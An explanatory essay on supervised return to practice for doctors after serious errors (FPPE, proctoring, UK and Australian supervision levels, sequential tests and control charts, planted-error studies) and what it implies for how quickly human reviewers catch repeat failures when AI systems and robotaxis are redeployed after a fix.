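# Supervised return to service after serious failures: what doctors on probation teach about redeploying AI systems

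## What probation after a serious error involves

In a supervised return to practice, a doctor who has made a serious error goes back to treating patients while colleagues check the work. A hospital can impose this on its own staff, and the public body that licenses doctors can impose it on any doctor it licenses. Companies that run artificial intelligence (AI) systems do something similar after a serious failure, called supervised redeployment. They change the software, limit what the system may do, and put it back into service while people check its work.

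For both doctors and AI systems, the index failure is the error that led to the restriction, and a repeat error is an error of the same kind after the return to service. Supervision protects people only if someone notices a repeat error and stops it before it affects many more people. Medicine has detailed written rules on who should supervise a returning doctor, how closely, and whom the supervisor should tell. The conditions on AI systems are often vaguer, so the medical rules are a useful place to start.

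### The hospital and the licensing board

In the United States, a hospital or a state medical board can restrict a doctor after a serious error. The hospital grants privileges, which are permissions to carry out particular treatments on its premises. The board grants the licence that the doctor needs to practise anywhere in the state.

The hospital's route usually starts with a review of what happened by the doctor's peers. If they doubt the doctor's competence, the hospital can open a focused professional practice evaluation (FPPE), a time-limited review of how the doctor performs. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, adopted its FPPE standards in 2007. *Proctoring as a competency assessment tool* (Sagin) links the revival of such checks to the federal Medicare and Medicaid agency, which stopped accepting education and training as sufficient proof and insisted that doctors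 demonstrate current competence. FPPE applies when a doctor joins a hospital, when a doctor on staff asks for a new privilege, and when someone questions a current doctor's care. Because all new privileges require a period of FPPE (Bowling, 2024, *Premier Health’s Focused Professional Practice Evaluation Process*), a doctor under FPPE has not necessarily done anything wrong.

Board probation, by contrast, follows a finding against the doctor. *About Physician Discipline*, a guide from the Federation of State Medical Boards, explains that a board receives a complaint or report, investigates, holds a hearing and then issues an order. The order may temporarily suspend the doctor's licence to practise, restrict it, for example by removing the right to prescribe, or impose conditions the doctor must meet to avoid a further sanction. Under probation, the doctor keeps working while the board monitors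 the licence for a specified time, often alongside retraining. If patients face immediate harm, the board can suspend the licence before it finishes investigating.

Probation is a legal status that does not by itself let anyone see the doctor's cases. That happens through practice monitoring, in which an outside doctor regularly reads a disciplined doctor's charts (patients' medical records), usually because a board has ordered it. A board can put a doctor on probation for alcohol abuse and monitor the doctor's health without anyone reading a chart. A patient who knows only that a doctor is on probation therefore knows very little about how likely a colleague is to catch that doctor's next clinical error.

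### One hospital's requirements

UCSF Medical Center's *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation (FPPE) Policy*, which three of the hospital's committees approved in April 2011, illustrates the hospital route. A review of a current doctor can start from the hospital's routine performance data, a trend that someone has spotted, a concern that reaches the department chair, or three or more malpractice claims within five years. Claims are a poor trigger for review because they tend to arrive long after the treatment, and the FSMB warns that they are not always a reliable measure of competence, since insurers sometimes settle without any finding of fault.

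When peer review leads to an FPPE, the department chair writes a plan, which two committees must approve. The review covers only the privileges in doubt, and the doctor keeps the rest in good standing. The chair and the doctor choose the evaluator together, which may help cooperation but gives the doctor a say in who evaluates them. The evaluator must have unrestricted privileges for any procedure they watch. Evaluators can watch a procedure, follow a patient's treatment as it happens, or read the record after discharge. The chair can also use simulation, conversations with nurses and consulting doctors, and reviewers from outside the hospital.

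For a doctor under review after an error, the policy sets no minimum number of cases or share of charts. Each doctor's plan has to set both, and the policy's only fixed requirement is that the plan have a time limit. The terms are more definite for new applicants, who should finish within 12 months, with up to six more if they have treated too few patients. An evaluator who becomes worried about a doctor's competence or a particular patient's care must "promptly notify the Department Chair", but the policy sets no deadline in hours or days.

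The doctor is released from supervision after completing the cases or meeting the other criteria in the plan, provided they have also met the standard of care. A doctor who completes the cases but performs badly may voluntarily give up the privilege or ask the Credentials Committee for a review. The policy does not provide for automatic suspension at that point, so any power to suspend would have to come from elsewhere in the hospital's rules.

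When an evaluator watches procedures to establish a doctor's competence, UCSF Medical Center counts only cases that the doctor completed successfully and as planned. A case in which the doctor had to fall back on the conventional method does not count. This is sensible if the aim is to make sure the doctor has enough successes, but a committee cannot calculate a failure rate unless someone also records the excluded cases.

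### Before, during or after treatment

In proctoring, a colleague assesses a doctor's cases. The American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP) policy for doctors seeking privileges describes three forms of proctoring that differ in timing. Hospitals can use the same methods after an error.

In prospective proctoring, the proctor examines the patient or the chart before treatment begins. The AAFP suggests it for risky procedures and for cases where it is hard to tell whether the patient needs the procedure. The Credentialing Resource Center's *Try a prospective approach to proctoring* recommends a conversation instead, in which the proctor asks how the doctor would handle a specific problem and listens to the reasoning. Prospective proctoring can prevent harm caused by a bad plan, such as an unnecessary operation or the wrong drug, but not harm caused by a slip of the hand or by a doctor who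 later departs from the plan.

Concurrent proctoring, with the colleague in the room, is the only form that can interrupt an error in progress, but the proctor's role makes interruption less certain. According to the AAFP, a proctor in most cases acts only as a monitor and has no physician-patient relationship. The AAFP wants hospitals to agree in writing to cover the damages if the doctor follows a proctor's orders and the patient is harmed, and to cover the proctor against a claim of battery. Without that cover, a proctor has a reason to hesitate before intervening. UCSF Medical Center likewise treats its evaluators as agents of the hospital, not as mentors or consultants, but still expects them to give emergency care if complications arise.

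Retrospective proctoring means reading charts after the treatment is over. It mainly helps later patients, since it cannot help the patient in the chart unless the harm is still reversible. It also depends on what the doctor wrote down. To save physicians' time, Credentialing Resource Center's *Implementing retrospective proctoring* advises having a nurse screen the records first and tab the main concerns. This helps the physician find problems in a thick file, but an error the nurse has not tabbed probably gets less of the physician's attention.

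The AAFP recommends concurrent proctoring for invasive procedures and considers retrospective review usually adequate for everything else. This is a professional body's judgement, given without figures on how many errors each method catches. Missed diagnoses and bad prescriptions don't involve invasive procedures, so doctors who make these errors tend to get retrospective review, which comes too late to help the patient concerned. Sagin advises most organisations to use all three forms.

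### Levels of supervision in the UK and Australia

Regulators in the United Kingdom and Australia have defined levels of supervision that differ mainly in where the supervisor must be. The General Medical Council (GMC) registers doctors in the UK, and its *Glossary for undertakings and conditions* (2018) defines three levels for doctors whose registration carries restrictions. The Australian Health Practitioner Regulation Agency (Ahpra) works with national boards for each health profession, and its *Supervised practice framework* (2022) defines four.

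| Regulator and level | Where the supervisor is | When the supervisor and doctor discuss cases |
|---|---|---|
| GMC: directly supervised | Present in person for all patient contact | Case discussion at least every fortnight, feedback session at least every week |
| GMC: closely supervised | On site and available at all times | Case discussion at least every fortnight, feedback session at least every week |
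| GMC: supervised | May be off site, but available to advise, for example by phone | Case discussion at least every fortnight |
| Ahpra: direct | Physically present at all times | Before the doctor treats each patient |
| Ahpra: indirect 1 | Always in the workplace | At agreed intervals and as necessary, including during treatment |
| Ahpra: indirect 2 | Reachable by phone or video and able to come in | At agreed intervals and as necessary, possibly after treatment |
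| Ahpra: remote | Reachable by phone or video, away from the workplace | At agreed intervals and as necessary, possibly after treatment |

Only direct supervision guarantees that a second doctor sees every patient encounter. At the other levels, the supervisor learns of a case mostly because the doctor asks for help or because it comes up at a meeting. The GMC lets both the supervisor and the doctor pick cases for the weekly feedback session. A doctor who does not realise that a decision was wrong has little reason to pick it, so catching the error depends largely on which cases the supervisor picks. The level of supervision also affects what the doctor may do alone. For example, a general practitioner may make unaccompanied home visits at the lowest UK level but not under close supervision.

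In both countries, supervision must be arranged before the doctor starts work. GMC restrictions citing version 16 of the glossary, a later version, have barred a closely supervised doctor from working until a senior doctor responsible for oversight has appointed the supervisor and approved the arrangements. In Australia, according to Ahpra's *FAQ*, a practitioner may start or return to practice only after the relevant board has approved the arrangement. Practitioners supervised for reasons other than a complaint, such as a long absence from work, can then move to less strict levels as they show competence. If the supervision follows a complaint, the level stays as the order set it, and the doctor must show a period of safe practice and apply for a review. Ahpra treats that supervision as complete only when the board decides that the conditions are no longer necessary.

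The table gives the 2022 wording of the Australian levels, which are changing. Haggan (2026), in *New framework launched*, reported that Ahpra and the boards published a revised framework in August 2026. According to Optometry Australia's *Advance copy of the revised Supervised Practice Framework now available*, the revision describes the levels more clearly and expands virtual supervision at Level 2.

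### The equivalents for AI systems

Operators and regulators of AI systems use different terms, many of them from self-driving cars. In a software recall, a manufacturer formally corrects a safety defect in a product already on the market. For a car, the manufacturer may do this by sending new software wirelessly. A recall is a form of remediation, like a doctor's retraining, and does not assign anyone to monitor whether the correction worked.

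An operating restriction limits where, when or for what purpose a system may run. A robotaxi company might keep its cars off motorways, or a software firm might remove an AI agent's ability to delete files. The closest medical parallel is a restricted licence. The restriction prevents repeat errors in the excluded situations, even when nobody is watching, but doesn't prevent errors elsewhere.

The other three arrangements involve people and correspond fairly well to the forms of medical supervision. With human approval of outputs, a person must accept a system's proposed message, code change or action before it takes effect, as a prospective proctor reviews a plan before treatment. A safety driver sits in an automated vehicle, ready to brake or steer. This is concurrent supervision, but the driver has a clear duty to intervene, which many medical proctors lack. With remote assistance, staff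 elsewhere advise a vehicle's driving system when it cannot resolve a situation, often without steering the car themselves.

Remote assistance has the same weakness as supervision by telephone. If the driving software classifies a stopped school bus as an ordinary parked vehicle, it detects no problem and doesn't request help, so the assistant may never see the encounter. Staff would have to find the error afterwards in recorded data, much as a retrospective proctor finds one in a chart. Software can also repeat an error on a larger scale, because many copies of the same program can make it on the same day, while a doctor repeats it with one patient at a time.

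### From the error to protection

After a doctor repeats an error, four things have to happen before supervision protects later patients from another repeat. Suppose a doctor whose index failure was prescribing penicillin to a patient with a recorded allergy returns to work and does it again. First, a supervisor has to look at that case. The sampling fraction, *q*, is the share of cases that a supervisor looks at. Second, the supervisor has to notice the error. Supervisor sensitivity, *s*, is the chance that a supervisor who looks at an erroneous case will notice the error. Third, the supervisor has to report it to a person or body with authority. Fourth, that person or body has to act.

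Detection delay runs from the first repeat error until a supervisor recognizes it. Action delay runs from then until a restriction stops the error. Detection delay can be measured in time or in cases, and the two can give very different impressions. Suppose the doctor is a general practitioner at the lowest UK level who relies on the fortnightly discussion. If the doctor prescribes the penicillin the day after a discussion, the next one is 13 days away. At 20 patients a day, five days a week, the doctor will have seen about 180 patients by then, and the supervisor still has to select the right case and spot the allergy.

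More frequent checks shorten only the first of these delays. Action delay depends on who must be told and what they must do before they can intervene. An Australian supervisor who believes that a doctor is putting the public at risk must notify Ahpra immediately. Under the AAFP policy, the proctor ordinarily writes a report, which the department chair forwards with a recommendation to the medical executive committee. A US board that cannot justify an emergency suspension must investigate and hold a hearing before it can act.

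Errors can also be noticed but not reported. The FSMB considered under-reporting serious enough to adopt a policy in 2016 urging doctors, hospitals and insurers to report any suspected unprofessional behaviour. If a colleague notices an error quickly but keeps quiet, the board may never act on it. A licensing record that gives only the date of the board's order doesn't show whether someone noticed the error and kept quiet or nobody noticed it.

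The same company often monitors an AI system, reports its problems and acts on them. It may be able to switch off a faulty function in every copy within hours, without a hearing. But it also bears the cost of doing so, and no one else is in a position to insist on it unless a regulator or an outside monitor sees the same data.

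## How many cases it takes to catch a repeat error

How soon a supervisor catches a returning doctor's repeat error depends on the error rate *p* (the share of cases in which the doctor repeats the error), the sampling fraction *q* (the share of charts the supervisor reads), and the supervisor's sensitivity *s* (the share of errors in those charts that the supervisor notices). If the doctor repeats the error in 2% of cases, and the supervisor reads a random 10% of the charts and notices half of the errors in them, the chance that a given case leads to a catch is *pqs* = 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.5, or one in a thousand.

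### Cases and errors before the first catch

We assume for now that cases are independent, meaning that an error in one doesn't change the chance of an error in the next. The chance that the supervisor catches no errors in *n* cases is (1 − pqs)^n, so the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − pqs)^n. After 100 cases, the supervisor in the example has had less than a 10% chance of catching any.

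The expected wait for the first catch, counted from the doctor's first case back at work, is 1/(pqs) cases. Here that is 1,000 cases, or 50 working days at 20 patients a day. Individual waits vary widely. Half end by about case 693, but one in twenty lasts about 3,000 cases or more. Detection delay is counted from the first repeat error, which comes on average at case 1/p, here case 50. The expected detection delay is therefore 950 cases.

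Each error has a chance *qs* of being caught, so the expected number of patients who suffer the error, up to and including the first catch, is 1/(*qs*), or 20 in the example. This number doesn't depend on the doctor's error rate. If retraining halves that rate, the supervisor takes twice as long to catch the first error, and the same number of patients suffer it in the meantime. Only closer supervision lowers the number. Reading half the charts instead of a tenth would cut it from 20 to 4, and reading all of them would cut it to 2, because this supervisor misses half the errors in the charts they read. Doubling *s*, which researchers can measure with planted errors, lowers the number as much as doubling *q*.

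These formulas hold only if charts are chosen at random. If the doctor picks the cases for discussion, as the UK rules allow, cases with errors may be much less likely to be reviewed than cases overall.

Errors continue during the action delay. A doctor who sees *r* cases a day makes about r × p × L further errors in a delay of *L* days, so 30 working days of committee meetings would add 12 errors to the 20. For software, the number of further errors can grow very quickly. An AI system that handles a million requests a day and repeats an error once in 10,000 makes 100 errors a day. If reviewers read 1% of the output and notice half the errors in it, they will catch the first after about 200 errors, which takes two days. Each day the company then spends deciding what to do adds 100 more.

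### What a clean record shows

Often the supervisor finds no errors, and someone has to decide whether that is good enough. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule of three to surgeons who were reporting complication rates of zero. The rule, which the statistician Hanley had published in 1983, puts the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate at about 3/*n* after *n* cases without an error.

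The exact limit is the error rate *p* that would produce a clean record over *n* cases only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* once *n* passes about 30. If the supervisor catches only a fraction *s* of errors, the limit rises to the exact figure divided by *s*, or about 3/(*ns*) for large *n*, where *n* counts only the cases the supervisor has checked.

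| Clean cases checked | Upper 95% limit, reviewer notices every error | Upper 95% limit, reviewer notices half |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 90% |
| 10 | 26% | 52% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 19% |
| 300 | 1% | 2% |

Five clean cases are therefore almost no evidence of a low error rate. If the reviewer notices only 40% of errors, five clean cases do not rule out any error rate, even 100%. Eypasch applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The risk could still have been as high as 0.4% in one series and 12% in another.

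When a fix follows a serious incident, it is harder to tell from later cases whether the fix improved anything. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, by Quigley, Revie and Dawson, describes a hospital where staff had misplaced a feeding tube, with serious consequences. The hospital estimated the earlier risk at 2 in 500 (0.4%) and began requiring a radiology consultant to check an X-ray before anyone used a new tube. Over the next two months, staff inserted 125 tubes with no known complications. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 2.4% for the new risk, six times the old rate, so the clean record does not show that the change helped.

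Quigley and colleagues consider the rule too pessimistic for such comparisons and suggest a best estimate of 2/(5n). That gives 0.32%, slightly below the earlier 0.4%. This may be a reasonable summary of the likely risk, but it would be a poor test of the fix. Even if the new check had changed nothing, the hospital would have had a 61% chance of 125 clean insertions. To show with 95% confidence that the risk had fallen below 0.4%, it would need about 750 clean insertions, which would take a year at the same pace.

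### Deciding between two error rates

For some errors, a single repeat is enough to act on. If a doctor who harmed a patient by ignoring a recorded allergy does it again, few supervisors would wait for a third case. Other errors, such as an incomplete examination or a questionable choice of drug, turn up now and then in the charts of competent doctors. For these, the supervisor has to decide whether the doctor's error rate is acceptable, and can use a sequential test, which updates the evidence after every chart. *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (Wald, 1945) describes the method as a rule for collecting cases until the evidence is strong enough to choose, with the investigator setting the risk of each kind of wrong decision beforehand.

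Take an acceptable error rate of 3% and an unacceptable one of 14%, two figures from research on the charts of doctors who returned to practice. Allow a 5% risk of flagging a doctor whose true rate is 3%, and a 5% risk of clearing one whose true rate is 14%. The reviewer keeps a running score, which starts at zero:

1. A chart with an error is 0.14/0.03 times as likely under the higher rate. The reviewer adds the natural logarithm of that ratio, 1.54.
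2. A clean chart is 0.86/0.97 times as likely under the higher rate. The reviewer adds the logarithm of that ratio, which is −0.12.
3. If the score reaches 2.94, the logarithm of 0.95/0.05, the reviewer flags the doctor. If it falls to −2.94, the reviewer clears the doctor. Otherwise the reviewer reads another chart.

One error cancels about 13 clean charts. Two errors in the first three charts are enough to flag a doctor, as are three in the first 16. Clearing a doctor takes 25 clean charts if there have been no errors and 38 if there has been one. By Wald's approximation, it takes an average of about 24 charts to flag a doctor with a 14% error rate and about 38 to clear one with a 3% rate. A reviewer who fixed the number of charts in advance would need 63 to keep the risks of wrongly flagging the 3% doctor and wrongly clearing the 14% doctor within 5% each. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that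 no other test with the same risks needs fewer observations on average.

The test is fast because it only chooses between two error rates, 3% and 14%. Twenty-five clean charts fit the lower rate much better, but they leave an upper limit of 11% by the exact form of the rule of three. Showing that the rate is below 3% would take 99 clean charts. If a doctor's true rate were about 7%, the test would take almost 50 charts on average and could end in favor of either 3% or 14%.

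The scores above also depend on the reviewer noticing every error. A reviewer who notices half of them sees a rate of 7% in a doctor whose true rate is 14%. With unadjusted scores, that reviewer would clear the doctor roughly half the time, instead of the intended 5%. Recalculating the scores to allow for the missed errors restores the intended risks but about doubles the number of charts, to 49 for flagging, 79 for clearing and 52 for a clean run.

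Wald's test ends with a decision, but a hospital may want to keep watching. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart uses the same scores, but the reviewer resets the total to zero whenever it would fall below zero. The doctor can't build up credit from past good work, so a later deterioration shows sooner. Suppose a hospital sets the alarm at 3.5. After ten clean charts, the total is still zero. An error raises it to 1.54, five clean charts lower it to 0.94, and a second error raises it to 2.48. Three more clean charts lower it to 2.12, and a third error raises it to 3.66, which sets off the alarm. Under Wald's test, the first ten clean charts would also have lowered the total, leaving it at 2.45 after the third error, short of the 2.94 needed to flag the doctor.

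### The price of a quick alarm

A CUSUM chart will eventually give a false alarm about a doctor whose performance has not changed, because a few errors will cluster by chance. Raising the alarm level makes false alarms rarer but delays real ones. Neuburger, Walker and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of control charts for monitoring clinical performance using binary data*, measured this trade-off for four kinds of chart, each set to give roughly one false alarm in every 10,000 patients. When a complication rate rose from 10% to 20%, the CUSUM chart signalled after an average of 70 patients. The simpler Shewhart chart, which plots the proportion of bad outcomes in each period against limits around the usual rate, took 200. When the rate rose from 1% to 3%, the CUSUM chart took 320 patients on average and the Shewhart chart 600. A surgeon with 200 operations a year would therefore work, on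 average, for more than a year and a half at triple the old complication rate before the CUSUM chart signalled.

A hospital can shorten the wait if it accepts more false alarms. Using a Shewhart chart to detect the rise from 1% to 3%, Neuburger and colleagues found that plotting every 30 patients instead of every 200 cut the average wait from 600 patients to 150. But false alarms then came every 840 patients instead of every 14,400. For a doctor already under supervision, this seems worthwhile, since a false alarm may lead only to a second reading of some patient records, but it would not be if every alarm meant suspension.

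Pooling results over long periods also takes time, so Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, recommend a CUSUM chart that adjusts for each patient's risk and updates after every case. Signals depend on the expected performance as well as the type of chart. *Development of a Charting Method to Monitor the Individual Performance of Surgeons* presents two CUSUM charts of the same surgeon's operating times, one that never signalled and one that signalled at the 52nd, 70th, 124th and 134th operations.

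Poloniecki, Sismanidis and colleagues (2004), in *Retrospective cohort study of false alarm rates*, ran seven tests on the record of a London hospital that suspended its heart transplants in 2000 after a run of deaths. They compared the 371 operations in the series with a benchmark of 15% mortality. Repeatedly comparing average mortality with the benchmark would have raised an alarm at operation 16, but that test had a 17% chance of a false alarm over the series. Wald's test had a 5% chance of a false alarm and signalled at operation 56. A test that required five deaths in a row had a 2.3% chance of a false alarm, but wouldn't have signalled until operation 230. By the end of the series, three tests still indicated excess deaths and four didn't. Poloniecki and colleagues point out that nobody can calculate the false alarm rate of a test chosen after the bad results are in. A supervisor therefore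 needs to choose the test, the benchmark and the alarm level before the doctor returns.

The benchmark alone can shift an alarm by years. In *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003) applied Wald's method to deaths among the patients of Harold Shipman, an English general practitioner who murdered many of them. The alarm would have come in 1985 or 1997, depending on the data source and on which doctors' patients served as the comparison.

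### Two trials of control charts

Better charts help patients only if someone responds usefully to them. The best evidence that charts can help comes from the SHEWHART trial in France. In *Effect of monitoring surgical outcomes using control charts*, Duclos, Chollet and colleagues (2020) randomised 40 surgical departments, 20 to use control charts and 20 to carry on as usual. They compared outcomes in 2014–15 and 2017–18 for 155,362 adults who had digestive surgery. Each department using charts received new ones every quarter, hung them in the operating room and discussed them at team meetings. A surgeon and a colleague led the work after three days of training. One point more than three standard deviations from the department's average counted as a signal, as did two of three successive points more than two standard deviations away.

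Major adverse events (death, a stay in intensive care, reoperation or a severe complication) rose from 10.9% to 11.1% of patients in the charting group and from 11.0% to 12.0% in the control group. After adjustment, charting lowered the risk by 0.9 percentage points relative to the control group (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 1.4), or one event avoided for every 114 patients. The odds of death fell by 16% relative to controls, though the interval was wide, from 1% to 29%. The rate of severe complications alone did not clearly change. Departments that followed the programme closely improved more.

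The charts may not have done this by raising alarms. Departments had a median of three signals in two years, including signals of improvement, yet the leaders recorded an average of 20 changes to care, so most of those changes can't have been responses to an alarm. Duclos and colleagues acknowledge that the attention to quality could explain the benefit, rather than the charts themselves. The trial also followed whole departments, quarter by quarter, and did not measure how soon anyone would notice one surgeon's repeat errors.

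*Early recognition and response to increases in surgical site infections* (Baker, Ilieş and colleagues, 2022) reports a more direct test of detection, a trial in 29 US community hospitals that covered 237,704 procedures. The hospitals added weekly control charts to their usual surveillance, starting in random order. The charts led to 74 formal investigations, against 24 from the usual surveillance, and revealed many more lapses in good practice, but infections did not fall. The rate was 0.87 per 100 procedures with the charts and 0.79 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

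### Counting relevant encounters

The calculations so far treat every case as an equal opportunity for a repeat error, but errors often cluster in rare situations. Suppose a robotaxi meets a stopped school bus on one trip in 10,000 and illegally passes one such bus in five. The company updates the software and reports 30,000 trips without a repeat. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the error rate at 1 in 10,000 trips. But those trips included only about three stopped school buses, and three clean encounters leave an upper limit of 63% on the rate of illegal passing. Even if the update did nothing, the cars had about an even chance of getting through all three without an error. During school holidays, they could drive a million trips without producing any evidence about school buses.

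The chance of a clean record is (1 − *f*)^*m*, where *m* is the number of relevant encounters and *f* is the failure rate per encounter. The number of other cases doesn't affect it. If a reviewer reads 300 clean charts from the doctor who prescribed penicillin to an allergic patient, but only six belong to allergic patients who needed an antibiotic, the upper limit on the relevant error rate is 39% instead of 1%.

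Counting encounters also reduces the work of supervision. In 100,000 trips, the robotaxis would meet about ten stopped school buses and pass two of them illegally. A reviewer who watched a random 1% of trips would watch 1,000 recordings and probably see no school bus. Even if the reviewer recognized every error in those recordings, the robotaxis would make about 100 errors before the reviewer caught one. The same reviewer would catch the very first error by watching just the ten recordings with a school bus. Finding those ten is difficult. If the company searches for them with labels from the driving software, it will miss the buses that the software misclassified, which matter most. It needs a separate source, such as bus routes and timetables or a different detection program.

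Errors can also cluster in time, as when a tired doctor has a bad week or a faulty map affects every car that uses it. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) analyses a model in which a failure changes the chance that the next run fails too. Suppose software fails in 1% of runs overall, but a failure is followed by another 90% of the time. Failures then come in bunches of about ten, with long clean stretches between them. The chance of 300 clean runs in a row is 73%, compared with 5% if failures were independent. A tester would need nearly 3,000 clean runs to learn as much as from 300 independent ones. Tests on a thousand cars with the same software on the same streets are not independent either.

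Recent work on autonomous vehicles uses very narrow categories. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) model a safety monitor that can override the driving software. They count its decisions within one "slice" of operation, such as dry urban streets by day, at junctions with traffic lights, at 10 to 15 metres per second, with one software version. Even within a slice, they call independence only approximate. They also show that an assessor using a log that records failures without their type can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when trying to be cautious. The type matters because a monitor can fail by braking for no reason or by ignoring a hazard, and only one of these may match the index failure.

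Interventions also make the count harder. If a safety driver brakes and there is no crash, the outcome doesn't show whether the software would have stopped by itself. Salako and Muhammad say that someone has to reconstruct what would have happened from the data before the intervention, and that the answer then depends on the simulation. A company that left these cases out would discard the encounters that most worried its drivers.

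### Failure-free operation after a fix

Engineers who assess nuclear safety software already count relevant encounters, which they call demands. A reactor's protection system matters only when conditions require a shutdown, so years of normal running are little evidence that it works, and testers use a simulator to produce realistic demands. In one such assessment, the target was a failure rate below one in 1,000 demands, with 99% confidence, which takes 4,602 demands without a failure. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, took up the problem of how many failure-free demands the next test should require if the software fails partway through and engineers fix the fault.

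Littlewood and Wright show that treating repaired software as new and repeating the same test can be too lenient, even though it gives no credit for the successes before the failure. An early failure is evidence of poor quality in general, and starting afresh discards that evidence. They kept the failure in the record, gave no credit for the fix, and calculated how many further clean demands were needed to meet each of two targets. The first is the original target. The second is a 99% chance that the next 46 demands will all succeed. At the outset, either target takes 4,602 clean demands.

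| Demand on which the first failure occurs | Further clean demands for a rate below 1 in 1,000 | Further clean demands for 46 future successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,634 | 9,228 |
| 1,000 | 5,635 | 8,229 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 | 7,196 |
| 4,602 | 2,033 | 4,627 |

A late failure makes the next test shorter than the original under the first target, but the next test is always longer under the second. Littlewood and Wright prefer the second because a 99% confidence limit leaves out how bad the rate might be in the remaining 1% of possibilities, while a prediction includes them. The first target is easy to apply to charts. Showing an error rate below 3% with 95% confidence takes 99 charts if none contains an error, and 157 in all if one does.

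Littlewood and Wright defend giving no credit for the fix by arguing that faults differ enormously in how much they contribute to failures, so removing one may hardly change how often the software fails. They admit that their method is not cautious enough in another respect, because their model leaves out the possibility that a fix introduces a new and worse fault. Whether a retrained doctor deserves more credit than repaired software depends on evidence about retraining, which this arithmetic can't provide.

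They also warn that software which keeps retaking the same test will eventually pass, even if nobody fixes it. A doctor whose count restarts at zero after each error will also eventually pass without improving. A doctor who makes errors on 14% of charts has a 2.3% chance of getting the first 25 right, but will take about 300 charts on average to get 25 right in a row. A rule that counts only successful cases, like the one UCSF Medical Center uses to establish competence, is weaker still, since any doctor who sometimes succeeds will reach the required number.

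*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) notes that road tests alone would need an infeasible number of miles to establish very low accident rates for self-driving cars. It proposes combining the tests with earlier evidence, such as confidence in the design, through conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian inference needs a complete statement of how likely every possible failure rate was before testing, which no assessor can honestly give. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that the conservative version needs only partial beliefs, then uses whichever complete statement fits them and gives the least favourable result. The assessor still has to justify the partial beliefs, and confidence in the design is harder to justify after an index failure.

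Each update also raises the question of how much the old record still counts. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires evidence for a reliability claim to come from the same version of the software, and requires some road testing of every version. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) counts old evidence in part when a vehicle moves to new conditions. In its worked example, the assessor starts with 80% confidence in the vehicle, and the new conditions contain fewer adverse scenarios than the old. After 200 clean scenarios in the new conditions, confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old conditions raises it only to 89.9%, where it levels off.

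An operator can also start by seeking confidence in only a short period of limited use. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how this could work for a new aircraft. Flight tests might cover 1,000 flights, far too few to establish the safety of the hundreds of millions that the type may eventually make. But regulators initially need confidence only in the first six months of a small fleet, and those months then provide evidence for a larger one. A formula based on Littlewood and Wright's assumptions indicates how fast such a fleet can grow. After *n* clean encounters, the chance that the next *m* will also be clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). A thousand clean encounters therefore give a 99% chance of ten more, a 91% chance of 100 more, and a 50% chance of another thousand.

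## Experiments with planted errors

How long a repeat error goes uncaught depends heavily on supervisor sensitivity, *s*. Ordinary supervision records can't be used to estimate *s*, because they leave out the errors the supervisor missed. Researchers therefore plant errors in a video, a drug order or a draft from an AI system, and count how many of the errors people notice.

### Watching a trainee on video

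Some of the oldest experiments concern senior doctors who assess trainees. The American Board of Internal Medicine had an exercise in which a faculty doctor watched a resident (a doctor in specialist training) question and examine a patient, then wrote comments on an open-ended form. Herbers, Noel and colleagues (1989), in *How accurate are faculty evaluations of clinical competence?*, showed 32 faculty doctors a video of a simulated exercise with scripted strengths and weaknesses. The doctors recorded very few of these on the form. When the researchers then asked specific questions, they found that the doctors had noticed many of the errors without writing them down. In a review of a doctor's practice, failing to record an error is almost as bad as missing it, because a committee that works from the evaluator's written report won't learn of it.

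In a larger randomised trial in 1992, *How well do internal medicine faculty members evaluate the clinical skills*, Noel, Herbers and colleagues showed 203 faculty doctors at 12 hospitals a video of one of two residents. Doctors with an open-ended form recorded only 30% of the resident's strengths and weaknesses, while those with a structured form that prompted them for detailed observations recorded 60% or more. Writers on medical training often cite the trial for a miss rate of 68% on the open-ended form, which would put *s* at 0.32. The 30% figure is close to that but isn't quite the same measure, because it covers strengths as well as errors.

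The structured form roughly doubled how much the doctors recorded. If it does the same for errors alone, using it would help as much as reading twice as many charts, with almost no extra effort. Some of the doctors also watched an instructional video on how to evaluate residents before using the form, but it made no further difference.

Even with better recording, doctors disagreed about the residents' clinical skills. Of the doctors who watched one resident, 31% rated that resident's skills unsatisfactory or marginal and 69% rated them satisfactory or superior. For the other resident, the split was 48% to 52%. A returning doctor's result may therefore depend a good deal on who evaluates them, and at UCSF Medical Center the doctor helps choose the evaluator.

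More intensive training has had mixed results. Kogan, Dine and colleagues (2023), in *Can Rater Training Improve the Quality and Accuracy of Workplace-Based Assessment*, randomised 94 doctors who taught residents, of whom 77 finished the study. The training group attended a session in person and then had spaced lessons online. Everyone assessed ten scripted videos before and after. Afterwards, the trained doctors made more accurate observations than the others (an average of 6.1 against 4.3), but also more inaccurate ones (3.5 against 2.4). About 64% of observations were accurate in both groups, so training made the doctors notice or write down more without making each observation more reliable. Kogan and colleagues also report that some of the trained doctors' strictness was inappropriate.

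The trained doctors did get better at judging how much supervision a resident needed, but they were still right only 58.1% of the time, compared with 49.7% in the control group. A supervisor of a returning doctor has to make a similar decision. *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations*, a review, describes an experiment with a shorter course, in which Weitz and colleagues gave some of 21 doctors a 90-minute workshop before they scored videos of 242 medical students. The workshop made the doctors stricter but had no measurable effect on their accuracy.

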